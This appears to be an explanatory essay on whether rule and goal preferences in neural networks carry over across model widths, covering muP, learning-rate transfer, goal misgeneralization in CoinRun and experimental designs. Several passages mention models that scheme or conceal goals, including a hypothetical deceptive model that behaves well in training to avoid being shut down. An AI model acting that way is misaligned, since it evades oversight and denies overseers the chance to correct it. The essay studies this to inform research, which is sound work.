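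Simon and colleagues themselves present the theory of hyperparameters as a source of coarse knowledge. They compare it to the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from a fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the pipe's diameter to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent. Predicting the path of a turbulent fluid is far harder. Similarly, a theory can predict how the best learning rate changes with width without predicting what the network will learn.

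A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* made a related distinction using statistical physics. Almost any substance can behave like a gas, whatever its details, but the stress at which a piece of metal fractures can depend closely on the particular sample. The best learning rate under muP seems to be a generic property, like gas behavior. If rule preference is more like fracture strength, a stable learning rate is a poor reason to expect stable rule preference. The commenter did not apply the comparison to learned rules, and it is only an analogy.

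### Double descent and the biases of larger models

The worked example shows that a rule could change with size while the learning rate stays the same. An older argument for expecting such a change starts from double descent, a pattern that sometimes appears when researchers train increasingly large models on a fixed dataset. The error on new data first falls, then rises as models become just large enough to fit every training example, a size called the interpolation threshold. Beyond that size, the error falls again.

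Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher posting as evhub, argued in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) that the improvement in larger models during the second fall must come from inductive bias, because every model past the threshold already fits the training data perfectly. If training favours simple functions, as Hubinger thinks it roughly does, then the larger models have learned simpler functions than the smaller ones, despite having more parameters. Hubinger measures simplicity by something like the length of the shortest description of what a model does, ignoring the noise in its weights.

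Hubinger argued that inductive bias still matters as models and datasets grow. The opposing view has a basis in Bayesian statistics, where enough evidence outweighs almost any starting assumption. Hubinger was concerned about mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. Such a model can produce complicated behaviour compactly, so a growing preference for simplicity could make one more likely to appear.

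If the argument is right, results from a small model could be misleading in a predictable direction. If "move right" is the simplest rule that fits the CoinRun training levels, a larger agent should be at least as likely as a small one to run past the coin. This conflicts with Koch and colleagues' conjecture that larger models may be less prone to goal misgeneralization when the true reward is hard to predict. A stable learning rate would be compatible with either prediction, because neither is based on the learning rate.

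A commenter, samsamoa, replied that double descent appears only when people train a model for much longer than necessary. They usually stop once performance on held-out data no longer improves, and with early stopping, larger models do better. In a private answer that samsamoa posted, Hubinger accepted that early stopping would remove the temporary rise in error, but said the broader point was that larger models still have "better inductive biases" in a meaningful sense. samsamoa responded that a greater capacity to fit data and a better inductive bias both improve performance smoothly over the whole range of sizes, with no sharp switch from one to the other, but admitted not fully understanding how the two combine.

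The reply is a good objection to the idea that biases suddenly start to matter at some special size. But it doesn't rule out a gradual change in bias, which is enough for the case against transfer. In the worked example, as a_s² rises smoothly from 0.5 to 1.5 and a_p² falls by the same amount, the conflict output moves smoothly from −0.5 to +0.5. The loss stays the same, but the model's answer flips when the two gains become equal. A smooth change in bias can therefore change behaviour abruptly, although measuring the output at several sizes might show the change coming.

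Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned the premise, accepting that double descent happens in some situations but doubting that it happens in most realistic ones. Shah also expected powerful AI systems to be too small to fit all their data perfectly, in which case it wouldn't matter whether larger models are simpler past the threshold. This seriously limits the argument, because Hubinger's firmest claim covers only models with zero training error on a fixed dataset, whereas companies usually give a larger language model more data. Shah also pointed out that inductive bias should matter more as a model grows on a fixed dataset, and less as the dataset grows for a model of fixed size. When both grow, these effects oppose each other.

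John Maxwell, another commenter, questioned the word "simple". It can mean that a function is smooth, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, or that it has a short description. A tall square wave, which jumps repeatedly between two values, has a short description but isn't smooth. If training favours smooth functions, it needn't favour the compact, goal-directed programs that worried Hubinger. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep networks minimize some precise form of complexity and, if so, which one. Until someone answers this, we can't use "larger models are simpler" to make a definite prediction about which of two rules a larger model will follow.

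### The answer from function convergence

The optimists' best answer is to argue from the convergence of the network's function instead of from learning rates. Hayou's proof shows why they lose little by doing so. For any fixed input, a deep linear network's output after t steps is a polynomial in the learning rate, and its coefficients approach fixed values as the network widens under muP. This convergence makes the best learning rate stable, provided the limiting loss has a single minimum.

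A best learning rate that keeps drifting suggests that the networks aren't approaching a limit of this kind. Hayou proves that under the standard parameterization, the best learning rate for the first step falls to zero as the network widens. A stable best learning rate removes that worry, but both models in the worked example would have one.

Optimists can also answer the worked example. Suppose its two models were a narrow and a wide version of one muP network, trained on the same examples in the same order. The network's output on the conflict input would then approach a single limit as width grows. Since the two models' outputs, −0.5 and +0.5, are 1 apart, at least one is 0.5 or more away from that limit. Optimists can say that the narrow model was too narrow to be a fair test.

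This is a good reply, but the optimist now has to show that the small model is already close to its limit on the inputs where the rules conflict. Tuning can't show this, because in the worked example the learning rate and the loss match perfectly while the outputs on conflict inputs are far apart. Theory gives little help with how wide the model must be. Hayou proves that the best learning rate after one step converges with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but gives no rate for later steps. The evidence therefore has to come from testing whether outputs on conflict inputs have stopped changing as the network widens.

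## The view that preferences between goals must be measured at several model sizes

Neither side has evidence of how networks of different widths behave on inputs where the rules conflict. On a third view, muP lets an experimenter compare narrow and wide networks fairly, but only running the comparison can show whether a preference between rules carries over. If 90 percent of CoinRun agents at width 256 run past a moved coin, someone who holds this view would want to measure widths 512, 1,024 and 2,048 before predicting the figure for 4,096.

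### What the concept of goal misgeneralization leaves open

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the concept can't be used to predict whether a model will learn the intended goal or a proxy, only to say that it could learn either. The outcome depends partly on chance, such as the initial weights. But they expect inductive bias to make one outcome much more likely in practice, and hope that understanding it better will eventually make prediction possible.

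Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples don't show how common it is. One example uses Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues about evaluating an expression with two unknowns, in which the model asks the user for each missing value. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Size alone therefore doesn't prevent the failure, but a result at one size can't show a trend. Shah and colleagues note that larger models, more data and more compute often make systems more robust in general, but they list how goal misgeneralization changes with scale as a question for future work.

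### Two proposals for studying which policy a model learns

In *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* (2025), AI safety researcher Daniel Tan asks which policy a language model learns by default when several would give a similar loss. He gives two reasons. First, developers can never train a model on every situation it will meet in use. Second, some kinds of misalignment, such as scheming, are hard to remove by rewarding good behaviour, so it would help if models tended to learn aligned policies by default.

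Tan proposes "generalization propensity evaluations", which each pair a narrow training signal with a test for a broader trait. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in other ways. CoinRun fits this format, with the end-of-level coins as the training signal and the moved coins as the test. The interventions Tan names, such as filtering the pretraining data, change the training, not the model's size, but experimenters could run the same evaluations at several sizes.

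A commenter asked whether "inductive bias" was the right term, since they understood it to mean something much lower-level than scheming. Tan agreed and said this was a reason to avoid the term. Tan wants an empirical science that studies high-level tendencies directly, though it would have to be consistent with theories of simpler cases. Tan also suggested that a model learns a policy more easily if it already has circuitry it can reuse.

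Language models of different sizes could prefer different policies after fine-tuning because they started with different knowledge. A CoinRun agent starts from random weights, which muP scales consistently across widths, but a language model starts fine-tuning with what it learned in pretraining. A larger model has usually learned more, and muP does not correct for that difference.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, calls for related research in *Learning Theory*, an agenda in its Alignment Project. The institute asks how much of a model's behaviour on new inputs depends on the random initial weights, and which training conditions reliably lead to one solution over another. It suggests the scale of the initial weights, the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data as candidates.

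In its agenda, UK AISI also asks whether researchers could define a measurable sign that a model trained by reinforcement learning is concealing a goal, at what scale that sign would spike, and whether simple scaling laws could predict the spike. It says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

### muP as an experimental control

If the learning rate can influence which rule a network learns, comparing two widths at mismatched learning rates mixes the effects of width and learning rate. This is hard to avoid under standard scaling. If CoinRun agents of widths 256 and 4,096 train at the same learning rate and the wider one collects fewer coins, it may keep dying because the rate was too high for it.

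Retuning the learning rate at each width doesn't fully solve the problem, because a very wide network under standard scaling still learns almost no features. Its preference between colour and shape, for example, might then reflect its random starting features, and the experimenter would mistakenly attribute to size an effect that a different scaling rule would have prevented.

muP largely removes both problems, so a change in rule preference is much more likely to be an effect of width. But the experimenter should check the base rate with a short search at each width, and measure rule preference at several rates close to the best one. Since a range of rates often gives nearly the same loss, the preference might change within that range. Weight decay needs separate treatment because muP's width rules don't cover it, and the simplest choice is to leave it out.

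muP also doesn't make networks learn equally much in the same number of steps. Wider networks usually reach a lower loss, and a network's preference may shift as training proceeds. It therefore makes sense to compare widths both after the same number of steps and at the same training loss. If narrow and wide agents differ in the first comparison but agree in the second, the wide ones may simply be further along the same path.

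### A test across widths

A first test should avoid reinforcement learning, because an agent's actions affect the data it sees. Experimenters could record a skilled player on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, and train networks to imitate the player's moves. The recorded moves would fit "get the coin" and "go to the right" equally well. Every network would see the same frames in the same order, and no frame twice. The experimenters would train many networks at widths 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 under muP, with the same depth and number of steps. Networks of the same width would differ only in their initial weights.

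Each network would then play levels with the coin moved. Counting coins isn't enough, since a network can miss a coin through clumsiness. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept incurring penalties. Only the second failure shows a wrong goal. The CoinRun test should therefore count separately how often the network takes the coin, passes it and finishes the level, or does neither.

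Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal, meaning that a little extra training would teach it to achieve that goal well. Experimenters can check this by briefly fine-tuning a copy of each network on levels where the coin has been moved.

A yes-or-no score would also miss intermediate goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, using shields for protection. Monsters were almost always around during its 25-step training episodes, so it mostly learned to collect shields. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, though fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would. Its goal lay between the intended one and always preferring shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one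 trained on 200-step episodes.

The imitation networks could be given a graded score on a fixed set of frames in which the coin sits on a ledge overhead. In these frames, the intended rule calls for jumping and the proxy calls for running right. The score is a margin, the network's logit for running minus its logit for jumping, averaged over the frames. If the margin is positive, the network follows the proxy.

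Let μ(n) be the average margin over seeds at width n, and s(n) its standard deviation. If the margins are roughly normally distributed, the share of networks that follow the proxy is

Φ(μ(n) / s(n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the share is 60 percent at width 256, which makes μ about a quarter of s. If μ stays the same and s shrinks like 1/√n, then at width 4,096 the two are about equal and the share is 84 percent. The share has risen by 24 points with no change in the average margin. A line drawn through the shares could easily mislead, so the experimenters should fit μ and s separately.

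One possible curve for the average margin is μ(n) = μ_∞ + Cn^(−β), the form that Vyas and colleagues fitted to losses. It has three constants, so a bad fit would be hard to detect with only four widths, and a fifth or sixth would help. The experimenters would use the curves to predict the share at width 4,096 and publish the prediction, with its uncertainty, before training any network that wide. They should also record the simplest alternative forecast, that the share will be the same as at 1,024, because the curves are useful only if they predict better than that.

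### How many seeds the test needs

Small numbers of seeds give very uncertain shares. The table shows 95 percent intervals, from Wilson's standard formula for proportions.

| Networks that follow the proxy | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

If 12 of 20 networks choose the proxy, the share among all networks that training could produce might be below half or above three quarters. A rise to 16 of 20 at the next width could easily be due to chance. An 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between 60 and 80 percent would require about 80 seeds at each width. Testing each network on more levels doesn't help with this, because it measures the same 20 networks more precisely without adding more networks to the sample.

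Training hundreds of seeds is practical at width 128 but perhaps not at 4,096. The number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of the width, so if those weights account for most of the compute, one run at width 4,096 takes as much compute as 256 runs at width 256. A prediction near 0 or 100 percent can be tested with fewer runs. For example, the curves might predict that 95 percent of the widest networks will follow the proxy. If three out of five follow the intended rule instead, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because a result that far off would occur only about 0.1 percent of the time if the prediction were right.

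### Growing the data and the training time

Companies normally increase data and training time along with model size, so a successful prediction at fixed data would answer only part of the question. The experimenters would then repeat the series, increasing data and training time along with width, for example by doubling the frames and steps whenever the width doubles. They would have to search for the learning rate again, because muP adjusts only for width. If the prediction succeeds in the first series and fails in the second, the likely cause is the extra data or longer training. Depth needs its own series because deeper networks relied more on the stronger feature in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

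A dataset can also stop being ambiguous as it grows. Suppose one level in 10,000 accidentally has its coin somewhere else. A set of 10,000 levels would contain about one such level, and a set of a million about a hundred. A large network trained on the bigger set might learn to get the coin because it saw more of these exceptions, rather than because of its size. The experimenters should remove the exceptions or report how many each network saw.

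### Whether the results would apply to much stronger systems

Some AI safety researchers would expect little from such a test, even if it succeeded. They argue that today's model organisms (models built or modified to study a particular failure) represent advanced AI so poorly that the findings will predictably fail to carry over, even to moderately different or stronger systems. They also object that model organism research deals almost entirely with strategic deception, which they consider a small part of the risk of human extinction from AI.

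There is some evidence that such findings can fail to carry over even between models of similar size. *The Model Organism Lottery* tested how well interpretability methods worked on 54 model organisms, built from two families of language models with about a billion parameters, using seven training techniques. The results depended strongly on the training technique, the behaviour, the interpretability method and the model's architecture. The study didn't measure which of two rules a model prefers, though, and those preferences might be more or less stable than the results it reports.

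*Three types of model organism* suggests a partial remedy: building several model organisms of the same future system by independent methods. If they behave alike, that is a reason to expect the real system to behave that way too. For rule preference, this would mean repeating the width series with reinforcement learning, other architectures and other ambiguous tasks. A commenter on the post cautioned that a model organism can show that a failure is possible but can never rule one out.

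The caution applies especially to failures that require abilities small models lack. Shah and colleagues imagine a deceptive model that pursues an unwanted goal but behaves in training exactly like a model with the intended goal, because it knows that people might otherwise shut it down. A small network that can't represent the people overseeing it can't learn this strategy, so the share of deceptive networks would be zero at every small width. A curve fitted to those zeros would predict zero for the large model too. The spike that UK AISI asks about could come just beyond the largest size measured.

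Others accept the objection for current model organisms but think that well-chosen studies of future AIs that are capable agents, but not superintelligent, could still be useful. They don't expect the findings to apply directly to a superintelligence. But repeated experiments might show how these less capable AIs form and protect stable values, which might suggest a general mathematical account of how training signals shape values. Even they aren't very hopeful, since the science could prove as intractable as psychology. It would also be expensive, because even the smallest model in the series would need the abilities that make the failure possible.

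## What determines the best learning rate, and why it changes little with width

Under muP, the best learning rate might hold steady because whole networks become alike as they widen, or because it depends on only a few properties of training, which settle at small widths while the rest of the network keeps changing. If whole networks become alike, a stable best learning rate is some evidence that a narrow CoinRun agent already behaves like a wide one, even on levels where the coin has been moved. If only a few properties settle, it is evidence about those properties, and the agent's choice between the coin and the end of the level may not depend on them.

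Hayou's *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* derives a stable best learning rate from the convergence of whole networks' outputs as width grows. After one training step, the output of a very wide deep linear network is linear in the learning rate, so the limiting loss is a parabola with a single lowest point. The argument gets harder with more steps. After two, higher powers of the learning rate remain in the limit, including the eighth in a network with three trained layers, so the limiting loss need not have just one lowest point. The proof shows that the best learning rate converges, but it doesn't explain why it converges so much sooner than the loss.

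### Sharpness and the largest stable learning rate

Sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, is one candidate for a property that settles early. A model with one weight w and loss ½λw², where λ is the curvature, shows how sharpness limits the learning rate. The gradient is λw, so a step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. Training converges only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/λ. If λ is 4, a learning rate of 0.25 reaches the minimum in one step. At 0.4, w overshoots zero at each step but shrinks to 60 percent of its previous size. At 0.6, it grows by 40 percent per step, and training diverges.

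The loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions of weight space. The direction with the highest curvature becomes unstable first, so the limit on the learning rate η is roughly 2/sharpness, where sharpness is the curvature in that direction. Sharpness also changes during training. It often rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, a pattern called the edge of stability.

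In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) compared sharpness across widths in small convolutional networks trained on small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Under muP, the sharpness curves nearly coincided throughout training, while the loss curves gradually separated. The team used a network of width 4,096 to approximate an infinitely wide one, measured how far each narrower network's loss and sharpness were from that network's values, and fitted each gap to a power of training time. The gap in loss grew with an exponent above 0.6, so doubling the training time multiplied it by at least 1.5, while the gap in sharpness shrank during training.

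The difference between the networks grew fastest in their tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a small training step on one example changes the output on another. The difference in the kernel's largest eigenvalue roughly quadrupled when training time doubled. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring learned rules from learning rates. Whether an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels runs past a moved coin depends on how those training steps affect its output on the new level, and the kernel describes such effects. But Noci and colleagues tracked the kernel's leading eigenvalues, not its entries for particular inputs, so they don't show that any answers changed.

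In their experiments, learning rates transferred when sharpness was about the same across sizes. Under a parameterization in which very wide networks stop learning features, sharpness fell with width and the best learning rate changed. The team found the same pattern when they deepened residual networks, which are built from blocks that each add a correction to their input. Sharpness was about the same across depths and the learning rate transferred when each block had one layer, but neither was true when each block had two.

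The reason sharpness agrees so closely across sizes is less certain. Noci and colleagues suggest that training pulls sharpness back towards the stability threshold whenever it moves away. If so, two networks with the same learning rate would end up with similar sharpness whatever rules they had learned, and we could infer little about the rest of the network from the agreement. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the deeper networks sharpness still agreed across sizes after settling below the threshold.

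Sharpness limits the learning rate but doesn't fully determine the best one. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* shows that, for a linear network with one trained layer, the best learning rate in long runs approaches 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest curvatures that matter for the task. If these are 4 and 1, the stability limit is 0.5 but the best rate is 0.4, which shrinks the error in both directions to 60 percent of its previous size at each step. If the smaller curvature were 2 in a wider network, the sharpness and the stability limit would stay the same, but the best rate would fall to 0.33. Noci and colleagues accept that factors other than sharpness may influence the best rate. They also found a small exception to the consistency of sharpness under muP. Late in training, sharpness starts to fall at a time that depends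 on width, which shifts the best rate slightly.

### Transfer where muP's assumptions fail

In language-model training, the best learning rate often transfers across widths even though the assumptions of muP's theory fail early. If transfer came from the convergence that the theory describes, it should weaken when those assumptions fail. The theory assumes that a weight update lines up with a layer's inputs much better than the random initial weights do, which is why muP gives wider hidden layers a smaller learning rate. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this alignment in models built like Meta's LLaMA and found that the assumption holds only briefly.

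The likely cause is the large batch size. Each batch contained about a million tokens, whereas the layers had at most about 6,000 inputs. When a training step changes a layer's response to a token, part of the change comes from that token and part from all the others in the batch. Each of the others has a weak, nearly random effect, but there are so many that their combined effect dominates. Soon the update aligns with the inputs no better than the existing weights do, regardless of the network's width. Wide and narrow networks then need updates of the same size relative to their weights to change their features at the same rate, but muP prescribes relatively smaller updates for wider networks.

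Weight decay corrects this. Under AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use, the relative size of the updates eventually depends only on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient. muP lowers the learning rate as width grows, so raising the coefficient by the same factor keeps the product constant. In runs of 20 billion tokens on models with up to a billion parameters, the best learning rate transferred well with this adjustment and poorly without it. With no weight decay, the result was in between.

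Kosson and colleagues conclude that in long runs muP mostly acts as a warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training. In a network 16 times wider, relative updates start at one sixteenth of the size they would have without muP's scaling, then catch up. When the team replaced muP's scaling with an explicit exponential warmup, the learning rate still transferred well, though training was a little less stable at high rates. A longer warmup of the usual linear kind did not work as well. In these runs, weight decay stabilizes how fast a network's features change relative to their size. Two networks' features could change at the same relative rate and still come to represent different things.

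The embedding layer's learning rate is another narrow cause. Kalra and Barkeshli trained GPT-style models of widths 128 to 2,048 for 10,000 steps. Their version of standard scaling already divides every learning rate by the width, which leaves four differences from muP: the embedding layer's learning rate, the normalization layers' learning rate, the initial output weights, and a scaling factor in the attention mechanism. They tested all 16 combinations of these differences.

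Under standard scaling, the best learning rate also settled as width grew, but training was unstable near it, and the error in fitting a simple scaling law to the loss was about three times as large as under muP. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to remove the difference, and lowering it in a muP network brought the instability back. Lowering it partway through a muP run raised the final loss by about 0.1 to 0.2, with larger increases for earlier switches, so later layers evidently didn't make up for an undertrained embedding.

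Each of the 16 configurations had only one seed, so small differences between them may be noise. Kalra and Barkeshli also disagree with Kosson and colleagues about how necessary weight decay is. Kalra and Barkeshli's most stable variants transferred reliably without it, and when they increased the training data along with model size, more weight decay made transfer less robust.

A learning rate can transfer even when a network's raw outputs, or logits, don't approach a limit. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* shows that the trade-off described earlier, between stable training and feature learning in very wide networks with standard scaling, depends on the loss function. With squared error, larger logits produce larger errors and larger gradients, and training diverges. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, first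 converts the logits into probabilities. Growing logits push these probabilities towards 0 or 1, but the gradients stay bounded. Training therefore remains stable at learning rates that shrink only like 1/√n as the width n grows, and at those rates the hidden layers keep learning features.

The experiments covered fully connected networks of widths up to 16,384 and language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With plain gradient descent and cross-entropy, dividing the learning rate by √n gave approximate transfer. But the theory predicts that the logits grow like √n in this regime, so a network 16 times wider would have logits about four times as large. An engineer could therefore tune the learning rate on a small model even though the logits have no finite limit as width grows, so a stable learning rate does not show that the outputs converge. The growth in logits is not evidence that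 the learned rule changes, because the wider network might still give the same answers with more confidence.

The paper also tested standard initial weights with muP's learning rates, a combination that earlier work had recommended for language models and that is close to Kalra and Barkeshli's repaired version of standard scaling. On image datasets, the best learning rate for this combination fell as width grew, although the largest stable rate stayed the same. The paper describes the conditions for transfer as "still poorly understood".

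### Fast and slow transfer

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) studies why the best learning rate settles before the loss does as networks get wider. It defines three gaps between a network of width n and an infinitely wide one. The table shows how each gap would change in two invented cases if the network became 16 times wider.

| Gap | What it measures | Fast transfer | Slow transfer |
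|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gap | Difference between the best losses at the two widths | Falls to 1/4 | Falls to 1/4 |
| Hyperparameter gap | Difference between the best settings at the two widths | Falls to 1/16 | Falls to 1/2 |
| Transfer gap | Extra loss if the infinitely wide network uses the setting tuned at width n | Falls to 1/256 | Falls to 1/4 |

The transfer gap is proportional to the square of the hyperparameter gap, because the loss is shaped like a parabola near its minimum. Transfer is fast if the transfer gap becomes negligible compared with the loss gap. If the loss gap shrinks like n^(−α) and the hyperparameter gap like n^(−β), transfer is fast exactly when β is greater than α/2. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, tuning a small model and then training a large one beats tuning the large one directly if and only if transfer is fast.

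If the loss converges, the transfer gap must shrink at least as fast as the loss gap. Whether it shrinks faster depends on the task, the architecture and the optimizer. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best regularization strength transfers fast in one simple model, a regression on fixed random features. They also find neural networks in which transfer isn't fast, even under muP.

In one of these experiments, a network with one hidden layer was trained to classify points in 64 dimensions as inside or outside a ball. The best learning rate approached a limit but was still changing visibly at large widths, and the fitted rates of convergence matched the slow case. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that this was due to the task, because a network of this kind must be extremely wide to represent the ball well. In another experiment, the target depended on a few hidden directions in random data.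 There the best learning rate shifted abruptly at width 8,192, which tuning only narrower networks might not have revealed, and the rate tuned on those networks was clearly worse for wider ones.

Transfer can work well without being fast by the definition. In an example from *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, the loss gap and the transfer gap both shrink like n^(−T) after T training steps. Because they shrink at the same rate, transfer isn't fast, but using a small network's learning rate still adds almost nothing to a large network's loss.

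### A part of training that stays the same and a part that changes

Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that fast transfer happens because most of the fall in the loss comes from a few directions of change in the weights. These directions lower the loss by nearly the same amount at every width, and they determine the best learning rate. Wider networks do better because of many weaker directions, which have little effect on the best learning rate.

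To test this, the team first averaged the weights over recent steps, which smooths out oscillations. The change in loss at each step is then almost exactly the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights. For a weight matrix with gradient G and update ΔW, they form the matrix

S = ½(GᵀΔW + ΔWᵀG).

The eigenvalues of S, one per direction, add up to the change in loss from this weight matrix. Adding the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude, over all layers and steps, gives the "top-k" part of the loss reduction, and the rest is the residual.

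They applied this to four-layer Llama-style transformers trained with Adam on WikiText-103 at widths from 128 to 2,048. The top 60 directions accounted for most of the fall in the loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width throughout training. The residual improved with width, especially later in training. The learning rate tuned at width 128 was also essentially the best at 2,048. Yet the part of the loss that more width can remove shrank only like n^(−0.52), where n is the width, so at width 2,048 it was still about a quarter of what it was at 128.

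A residual that differs between widths doesn't change the best learning rate if, at each width, the residual is the same at every learning rate. Suppose the top directions contribute (x − 1)² to the final loss at both widths, where x is the logarithm of the learning rate, and the residual adds 0.5 in a narrow network and 0.1 in a wide one. Both losses are lowest at x = 1. In the Llama runs, the residual curves weren't perfectly flat, but near the best learning rate they were flatter than the top-k curves.

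This is good evidence that the best learning rate can stabilize as width grows even if the whole network doesn't, though Ghosh and colleagues describe it as qualitative. For the comparison across learning rates, they chose the number of top directions with an algorithm designed to find a suitable balance, and they treated the width-2,048 network as infinitely wide. In the linear network with one trained layer, some differences due to finite width change the loss without moving the best learning rate, as the conjecture requires. But all of that network's loss reduction at each step lies in a single direction whether or not transfer is fast, so concentration in a few directions is not enough to make transfer fast.

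The optimizer also affects how well the learning rate transfers. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, evens out the size of each update across directions, which spreads the loss reduction over more of them. In the same Llama setup, only about the top 10 directions contributed the same amount at every width. The best learning rate moved more than under Adam, and the best rate at width 128 did noticeably worse in the widest networks than their own best rate. Transfer improved greatly with a related optimizer that evens out fewer directions, but the split still looked much like Muon's, which the conjecture in its present form doesn't explain.

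### Easy and hard examples

Ghosh and colleagues also asked which examples a network learns through the top directions. They trained two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and gave each image an index equal to the average rank of the directions that changed its loss, weighted by how much each direction contributed to the change. An image learned entirely through the strongest direction would have an index of 1.

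At width 128, the index could be as high as 128 but averaged only 12.9. The images with the lowest indices were simple pictures of aeroplanes, which the network learned early. Those with the highest indices were complex pictures from several classes, which it did not learn well. Networks of different widths and seeds had more images in common in their lowest 5 percent than in their highest 5 percent.

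How well the learning rate transferred across widths depended on the test images. On the quarter of images with the lowest indices, the best learning rate was almost the same at every width and close to the best rate for the whole test set. On the 5 percent with the highest indices, the best rate fell as width grew, and the rate from the narrowest network did noticeably worse on wide networks. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a transferred learning rate may be a poor choice if a model will be used mostly on hard examples. They have not yet repeated this analysis on language models.

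### Possible consequences for learned rules

None of these experiments included conflict inputs, so any conclusion about learned rules is an inference. The most natural inference is that rules learned late or from rare examples are less likely to carry over from a small model, because width changes the residual most. Suppose the training set is like the bird photographs described earlier, where the background matches the bird in 95 percent of cases and the other 5 percent are exceptions. A narrow and a wide network might end training as follows.

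| | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary photographs | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Loss on exceptions | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average loss | 0.079 | 0.039 |
| Probability given to the right answer on a typical exception | 30% | 67% |

The ordinary photographs could give both networks the same best learning rate. But on a typical exception, the narrow network would classify the image by its background and the wide one by the bird. Studying the narrow network would then reveal a real shortcut, since both networks learn to use the background, but it would lead us to overestimate how much the wide network relies on it.

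This kind of overstatement is most likely when the training data contain a few exceptions. The original CoinRun training had none, so the reward would not push a wider agent away from an easy shortcut that fits all the data. The shortcut could be just as strong in that agent as in a smaller one.

A problem could also look less serious in small models than it is in large ones, because the part of training that changes with width may include learning proxy rules as well as intended ones. For example, a faint camera mark in a few hundred photographs might happen to predict the label. If a wide network came to rely on the mark whenever it appeared but a narrow one never learned to use it, tests on the narrow network would miss the shortcut.

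Even the stable part matches across widths only in how much it lowers the loss. In the earlier example with two weights, a single direction produced all of the loss reduction, which was identical in the small and large models, yet the models gave opposite answers on the conflict input. A shortcut that belongs to the top directions at every width is therefore a good candidate for transfer, but it may still not transfer.

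Experimenters could test part of this inference by training networks of several widths on the bird photographs and comparing the existing index for ordinary photographs and exceptions. If the exceptions had much higher indices, and wider networks improved mainly on them, small models would probably exaggerate the shortcut. If both groups depended on the same few directions, there would be little reason to expect this.

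## Why models with the same loss can learn different rules

The two-weight model described earlier proved that networks with identical losses can give opposite answers on a conflict input, but it relied on hand-picked gains. In real networks, changing only the random seed can have the same effect. If two networks of the same size can learn different rules by chance, a small and a large network with matching losses may do so too. Optimists reply that chance matters less as networks widen, so the disagreement is about how wide networks must be for this to happen and which rule they then learn.

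### Two rules for forming a question

Question formation is a standard test of grammar learning in which a network turns a statement into a yes-or-no question. For example, "The dog will chase the cat that can't swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can't swim?" Two rules produce this question. The intended rule is the hierarchical rule of English, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "will" or "can't") to the front. The proxy is a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules give different questions for "The dog that can't swim will bark." The hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can't swim bark?", and the linear rule gives "Can't the dog that swim will bark?"

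In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained six-layer transformers on this task from 50 random seeds. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The models also had to copy statements word for word, some of which had a clause in the middle, like the one about the dog that can't swim. Training loss was consistent across seeds, and the models answered new ambiguous questions perfectly. On conflict inputs, their scores ranged from 0 percent (always following the linear rule) to 100 percent (always following the hierarchical rule).

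The rule also changed within single runs. On the standard dataset, every run followed the linear rule just after its training loss levelled off. Many runs later moved towards the hierarchical rule, and some swung widely between the two, while the training loss and the accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady. Anyone who stopped training when the loss levelled off would have concluded that all seeds learn the linear rule. The runs that settled ended at either 0 or 100 percent.

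Chance mattered most when different parts of the data favoured different rules. No run learned the hierarchical rule when none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, and most runs learned it when all of them did. Mixing the two kinds of statement produced more unstable runs, and with some mixtures the stable runs split between the rules.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used the same task to study the effect of size. They trained networks from 80 random seeds per setting, with a clause in the middle of 90 percent of the copied statements. Three-layer networks formed a single cluster, scoring around 70 percent on conflict inputs. Six-layer networks formed two clusters, with most runs at 100 percent and some at 0. Zhao and colleagues think the three-layer networks lacked the capacity to learn either rule properly.

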